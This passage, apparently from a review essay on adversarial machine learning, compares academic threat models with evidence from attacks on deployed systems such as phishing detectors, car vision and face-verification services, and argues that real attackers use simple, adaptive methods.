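In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report lessons from attacking deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers worked at Microsoft and the University of Washington and had full access to the systems. They concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples, which make small changes to pixels, were not a significant concern for real deployments. Most of the relevant attackers could not make such changes, and those who could did not have to keep them small.

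Studying one model at a time missed many weaknesses, which often arose from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. In one recurring problem, a model that should have stopped invalid inputs let them through, and the next model acted on data it was not designed to handle. Testers could miss this problem even when each model scored well for robustness.

Tests that report accuracy against perturbations of a given size make a third assumption, that the attacker's abilities stay fixed. Evtimov and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt. For example, if a car's vision system is retrained to ignore projected images of pedestrians, the attacker may just try something else. Biggio and Roli advise anticipating attacks repeatedly, which accounts for this adaptation better than a single robustness score does.

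An attacker's knowledge is an incomplete measure of how dangerous they are. Even when the researchers had the models' architecture, parameters and configuration, they seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, which would hinder even a white-box attacker who needs more than one try. However, they give no figure for how often first attempts succeeded, and readers can't check because only the researchers had access to the systems.

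The same study supports one category that the 2025 edition largely dropped. The SoK had separated attackers who set a model's inputs directly from those who must work through the physical world. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks are much harder. Replacing an image file is trivial, but making a physical object that fools a camera takes expertise, and in their tests the effect was inconsistent from one video frame to the next. The NIST report mentions physical attacks only as a kind of evasion, so its main axes don't show where in the system the attacker gets in.

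Researchers have paid relatively little attention to whole systems. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) found 52 papers on security threats, of which 30 concerned the model, 15 the data and only seven the wider system. Chen and Babar criticise a 2018 paper by Papernot and colleagues, apparently the SoK, for covering only algorithms and training data, and call its scope outdated. The criticism is unfair to the SoK, which also covers the data pipeline and trust model, but it reasonably describes most of the attacks available for the SoK to classify.

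*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, examined attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation.

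This is good evidence that simple evasion happens, but it can't rule out sophisticated evasion, because the sample contains only pages the classifier was unsure about. An attacker who followed Biggio and Roli's definition would try to make the classifier confidently wrong, and if the attack succeeded, the page would not be in the sample.

Fraud against face recognition also differs from the attacks in the surveys. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs or videos of other people. These attempts fit the broad category of evasion, and most are impersonation, but the norm of the perturbation would not be a useful measure of a mask.

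In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues compared what the six most studied kinds of attack require with how 271 practitioners in industry said they used AI. All six threat models applied to some systems in use, but research often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would rarely have. A survey can establish what access systems allow, but not how often anyone exploits it. White-box tests may still be useful to defenders who want to know the worst case. But a company that reads about a successful white-box attack should first check whether an outsider could obtain the same information about its own model.
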